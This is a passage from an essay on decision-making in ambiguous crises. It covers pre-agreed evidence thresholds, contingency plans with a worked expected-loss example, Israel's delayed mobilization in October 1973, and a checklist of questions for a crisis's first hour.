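In *Proactively Planning for Possible Future Crises* (2025), Ralph Keeney, Robin Gregory and Slovic argue for preparing decisions in advance. Keeney, a decision analyst, has long advised people to state what they want to achieve before they list their options, because people who start with the list tend to include only familiar options. In the invented example of the aircraft flying toward a barracks, officials could debate in peacetime how to weigh 300 passengers against 900 soldiers. On the night, the minister would then start from values that fear and anger had not altered.

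Officials can also agree in advance on how much evidence an action requires. American officers look for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radars, before they treat a missile warning as credible. A government could similarly decide not to accuse another state of an attack solely because the attacker used a hacking tool that anyone can download. Such a rule stops people from lowering the standard when they are rushed. But it can fail if an attack takes a form that officials did not expect, such as a low-flying missile that only one kind of sensor can detect.

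Contingency plans involve a similar trade-off, because they save time but may not suit the event. Suppose hospital computers are failing across a country, and an old plan calls for disconnecting every hospital at once. If malicious software is spreading, the plan limits the harm to 20 canceled operations. If the cause is a faulty update, disconnecting the hospitals cuts them off from the repair, and they cancel 120. Working out a new response takes hours and leads to 60 canceled operations in either case.

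If the chance of malicious software is 70%, following the plan means losing 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 120 = 50 operations on average, which is better than starting from nothing. If engineers can establish the cause in half an hour, and the delay means losing five more operations, then checking first and using the plan only if it fits would reduce the average loss to 5 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 37. With these numbers, officials should skip the check only if they are already more than about 92% sure that the plan fits.

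A finished plan looks ready to use, so hurried officials are tempted to skip checking whether the conditions it assumes are present. Planners can make this check easier by listing those conditions on the first page, along with what to do if one is missing. They can also divide the plan into parts that officials can use separately.

### The cost of waiting in October 1973

Waiting can also be a mistake. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence had, in effect, an evidence threshold for expecting war. It believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Analysts therefore dismissed the Egyptian troops massing along the Suez Canal as an exercise. Israel had also made expensive preparations after an alarm that spring, and no attack had followed, which made those who doubted that war was coming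 more convincing in October.

Before dawn on October 6, a well-placed Egyptian source warned that war would begin that day. Israeli leaders expected it at about sunset. David Elazar, the chief of staff, wanted to mobilize all the reserves and strike Syria from the air first. Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, preferred a smaller mobilization. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large one shortly after nine o'clock, about five hours after the warning arrived. She refused the air strike because she feared the United States would blame Israel for the war and withhold help.

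Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon. On the Golan Heights, roughly 180 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian ones, and most of the reserves were still on their way.

Meir mobilized late and decided against an air strike. The delay left the front badly short of soldiers, and Israel could have called up reservists early and sent them home if no attack came. An air strike might have saved Israeli lives, but it could not have been undone, and Israel might have lost the American weapons that began to arrive in large numbers a week later. Leaders who face an ambiguous threat can therefore often take precautions at once and delay the irreversible step. Precautions have risks too, because the other side may read mobilization as preparation for an attack, and each false alarm makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

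After the war, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas took Israel by surprise. That failure is consistent with George's doubts about official dissenters, though one failure does not prove that the unit never helped.

### Questions for the first hour

An adviser could ask a leader and her staff these questions during the first hour of an ambiguous incident. If there are only a few minutes, the first two matter most.

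1. **Who set the deadline, and what would we lose by answering an hour later?** In Janis and Mann's model, a deadline need not be real to produce hypervigilance.
2. **Which of these reports come from separate sources?** Most of what the captain of the Vincennes heard came through the same few people.
3. **What would we expect to see if this were a fault or an accident?** Petrov doubted the Soviet warning because five missiles made little sense as a first strike.
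4. **Would we believe the first report if it had arrived last?** Hurried people in Kruglanski and Freund's experiments gave too much weight to whatever they read first.
5. **Does the list of options include waiting and checking?** More people in Weiner's survey decided not to launch when the list offered that choice.
6. **What does our plan assume, and is it true today?** Russian generals had no plan for a partial mobilization in 1914, when their government needed one.
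7. **What can we do now that we could reverse tomorrow?** An earlier mobilization would have protected Israel in 1973 without committing it to war.
8. **Whom can we call on the other side, and what can we tell them that they can verify?** Johnson's message about the Liberty explained aircraft movements that Soviet forces could watch for themselves.
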